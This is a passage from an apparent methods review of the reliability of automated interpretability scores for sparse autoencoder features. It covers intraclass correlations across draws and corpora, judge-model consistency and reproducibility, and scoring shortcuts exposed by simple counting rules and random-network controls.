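| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on the wording of the explanation but changed a lot with the passages. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that two runs produce similar explanations therefore does not show that their scores are similar, and the scores need to be compared directly.

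New draws also changed which features ranked highest. The lift for top-ten lists, where 1 is chance, was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus for simulation, 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, and 1.7 and 2.2 for purity. Only fuzzing was clearly above chance, at 6.2 and 4.5. By contrast, paraphrasing gave detection a lift of about 43 on both models, or nine shared features out of ten.

The small number of test passages may explain much of the noise in simulation. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints has the judge give one number per passage. If the judge followed that prompt, each score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 pairs of numbers. Correlations between unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33 for 10 pairs and 0.23 for 20. The standard deviations of the features' scores within a draw were similar, at 0.21 to 0.35.

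### What the negative ICCs mean

ICC(1,1), the version Van der Ben and colleagues use for draws, can be negative even when the ranking of features is perfectly stable. They interpret the negative ICC for simulation as meaning that the rankings are less consistent than chance, but a negative value alone doesn't show this. Suppose feature A scores 0.2 in one run and 0.6 in the next, and feature B scores 0.3 and 0.7. B scores 0.1 higher than A both times, but ICC(1,1) is −0.78 because it counts the rise of 0.4 in both features as error. ICC(3,1), which ignores a shift shared by all features, is 1.

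The average scores suggest that something similar happened here:

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The simulation averages varied by more than half a point between draws, in nearly the same pattern for two unrelated models. Purity had a similar pattern. Because each average covers more than 150 features, the simulation averages would have differed by only a few hundredths if each draw had sampled independently for every feature. One possible cause of the larger differences is that each draw used one seed for all features, and so took passages at the same positions, say the 3rd, 17th and 42nd, from every feature's list.

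The published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the ICC without this shift. For simulation, the estimated ICC(3,1) is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. For purity, it is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.01 on Apertus. These values are no longer negative but still very low, which is consistent with the near-chance overlap of the top-ten lists. A single draw therefore still cannot identify the best-explained features.

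The paper's broader claim that average scores are stable while scores for individual features change is true of detection and fuzzing, but not of simulation and purity, whose averages also changed with new draws.

### Low spread and near-chance scores

Detection had a low ICC under new draws partly because the features' scores were so similar, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. With ten passages of each kind, one changed answer moves a score by 0.05, and the standard error of measurement was also about 0.05. A typical error was therefore equivalent to one changed answer, which was enough to reorder the features. A study with more test passages, or with a mixture of very good and very poor explanations, could find a much higher ICC.

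Averaging several draws would also raise the ICC. The formula for averages of several runs gives the mean of five draws an ICC of about 0.5 for detection on Pythia. Apertus would need 14 draws to reach the same level.

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone because its scores were unreliable under every change. But their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, so there was little signal to reproduce. Other implementations do much better. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their explanations, in which the judges averaged 0.838 on the same scale. The low reliability may therefore come from van der Ben and colleagues' implementation rather than from fuzzing itself.

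### Pipeline choices against SAE architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs to compare the effect of SAE architecture with that of the pipeline choices. They estimated how much each factor contributed to the variance in scores. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the architecture for 2%. The architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the architecture did for every score on both models.

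This comparison probably understates the importance of architecture. Pipeline choices can change each feature's score separately, but different SAEs have different features, so the effect of architecture can only appear as a difference between average scores. On Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. By that measure the two factors matter about equally, although architecture accounted for 2% of the variance and corpus for 38%. The difference between architectures was also sizable on Apertus, where the published averages put BatchTopK about 0.7 standard deviations above Matryoshka on detection.

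Differences between corpora can also be real. A feature for legal language may have a clear meaning in the Pile and hardly any in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general collections of text. However, a new corpus always brings new passages, so part of the "corpus" effect is probably the same sampling noise as in the draws. The choice of corpus also affects which features researchers can score. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating passages.

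The study covers three architectures, one layer per model, one judge and two explainers of similar ability, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Its warning about comparing scores between papers is still well supported. A shift that affects all features largely cancels out when two SAEs are scored on the same draw, but not when two papers use different draws. In this study, such a shift could change the average simulation score by 0.6.

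### A stability check and a reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before researchers interpret any scores. The researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, usually the draw because that is cheapest, and then calculates two numbers:

- **ICC:** a value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
- **Top-k lift:** a value below 2 means that the list of best features is close to a random selection.

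Passing both thresholds is only a minimum requirement. Under new draws, none of the four scores in the study reached an ICC of 0.5 on either model, though fuzzing passed the lift threshold on both. Also reporting the average for each draw and ICC(3,1) would reveal a shared shift. The check is feasible for a few hundred features. Each feature needs one explanation and four scores per draw, and five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

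The accompanying list asks papers to report:

- the corpus, with its size and type of text
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the judge. Papers should report its name and version too, because two judges can give very different scores.

### How well a judge agrees with itself

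Some of the variation in explanation scores could come from the judge model scoring the same explanation differently on repeated runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured this kind of variation on a different task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the alignment of 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10, three times each at temperature 0. It gave 94% of the completions the same score all three times, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.977. Raising the temperature to 0.3 changed the scores by only 0.21 points on average.

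A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed much less with Claude. Their scores differed by 2.27 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.60 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of completions either 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Claude. Repeating the scoring with only one judge would not have revealed this difference.

The ICC of 0.977 may be higher than a judge would reach on feature explanations, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose about equal numbers of low, middle and high scores.

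Van der Ben and colleagues do not report scoring the same explanation twice on the same passages, but their paraphrase experiment limits how inconsistent the judge could have been, because the variation between paraphrases includes any inconsistency in the judge. The ICC for simulation was 0.86 and 0.93, so the judge must have been fairly consistent there. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the lower ICC for fuzzing, 0.24 and 0.27, to sensitivity to surface wording, but an inconsistent judge would produce the same result. Scoring the original wording several times would distinguish between these two causes.

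### Hosted models and saved answers

Many judges are models that a company runs on its own servers. Users often cannot set a seed, and they cannot control the batch size, so even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer. The company can also update or withdraw the model.

Chen could not exactly reproduce the scores from the runs on Neuronpedia. One of the two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available, so Chen had to use another model for new tests. The other, Llama 3.1 70B, has public weights, which keep the model available but do not guarantee the same scores. Chen's local copy scored 0.861 on the same items for which the stored runs averaged 0.812.

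Saving every answer only partly solves the problem. Chen could recalculate the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash because Neuronpedia had stored the model's answer for each passage. But the site had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the original code, which resets its random seed to 22 before placing them on non-activating passages. Researchers should save the full prompt and the raw reply, along with the model's version and the date.

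Many programs also save answers and automatically reuse them when a prompt is repeated. This saves money and makes an analysis exactly repeatable, but like a fixed seed, it hides variation between runs. A researcher who forgets to turn the cache off will measure perfect repeatability, because the judge model is not run a second time. Saved answers also can't provide scores for a new explanation or passage.

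### High scores without reading the explanation

Some faults recur in every run, so repeating the run cannot reveal them. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, passages on which the feature was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for passages on which it was active. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and ignores the explanation and the text. The rule scored 0.969 when given the number of marks on the inactive passages, while the language models scored 0.838. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844.

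The fixed seed made the problem worse. Because the code reset the seed each time, the marks on inactive passages landed in the same positions and almost never on the middle token. A rule that only checks whether the middle token is marked scored 0.979, but would have scored 0.880 with randomly placed marks.

Llama 3.1 70B seems not to have relied on these clues, since its score changed by only 0.001 when Chen removed them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Chen could not retest, may have used the middle token. Among passages on which the feature was active, Gemini accepted those with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on them. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score that a counting rule can beat is poor evidence that an explanation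 is good, and Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. Swapping explanations between features is another useful test. On 49 features with freshly cut passages, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the explanations.

### Plausible explanations for random networks

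A judge can read an explanation correctly and still give a high score to a feature that reflects nothing the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

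Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap between them was larger in small models. In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but fed the model random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to about chance. The pipeline can therefore detect when features have no consistent meaning.

A random network can get good scores because its input is still ordinary text. If the word "sea" always produces roughly the same activations, an SAE can learn a feature for it, and "the word 'sea'" is an accurate explanation of that feature. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference because it measures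 only how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that SAEs have learned anything from trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model, keeping some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values throughout training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores come from a single run, so the 0.03 gap could be noise, but a large advantage for full training seems unlikely in this setting.

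Explanation scores give some information about which features recur across SAE seeds. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones.
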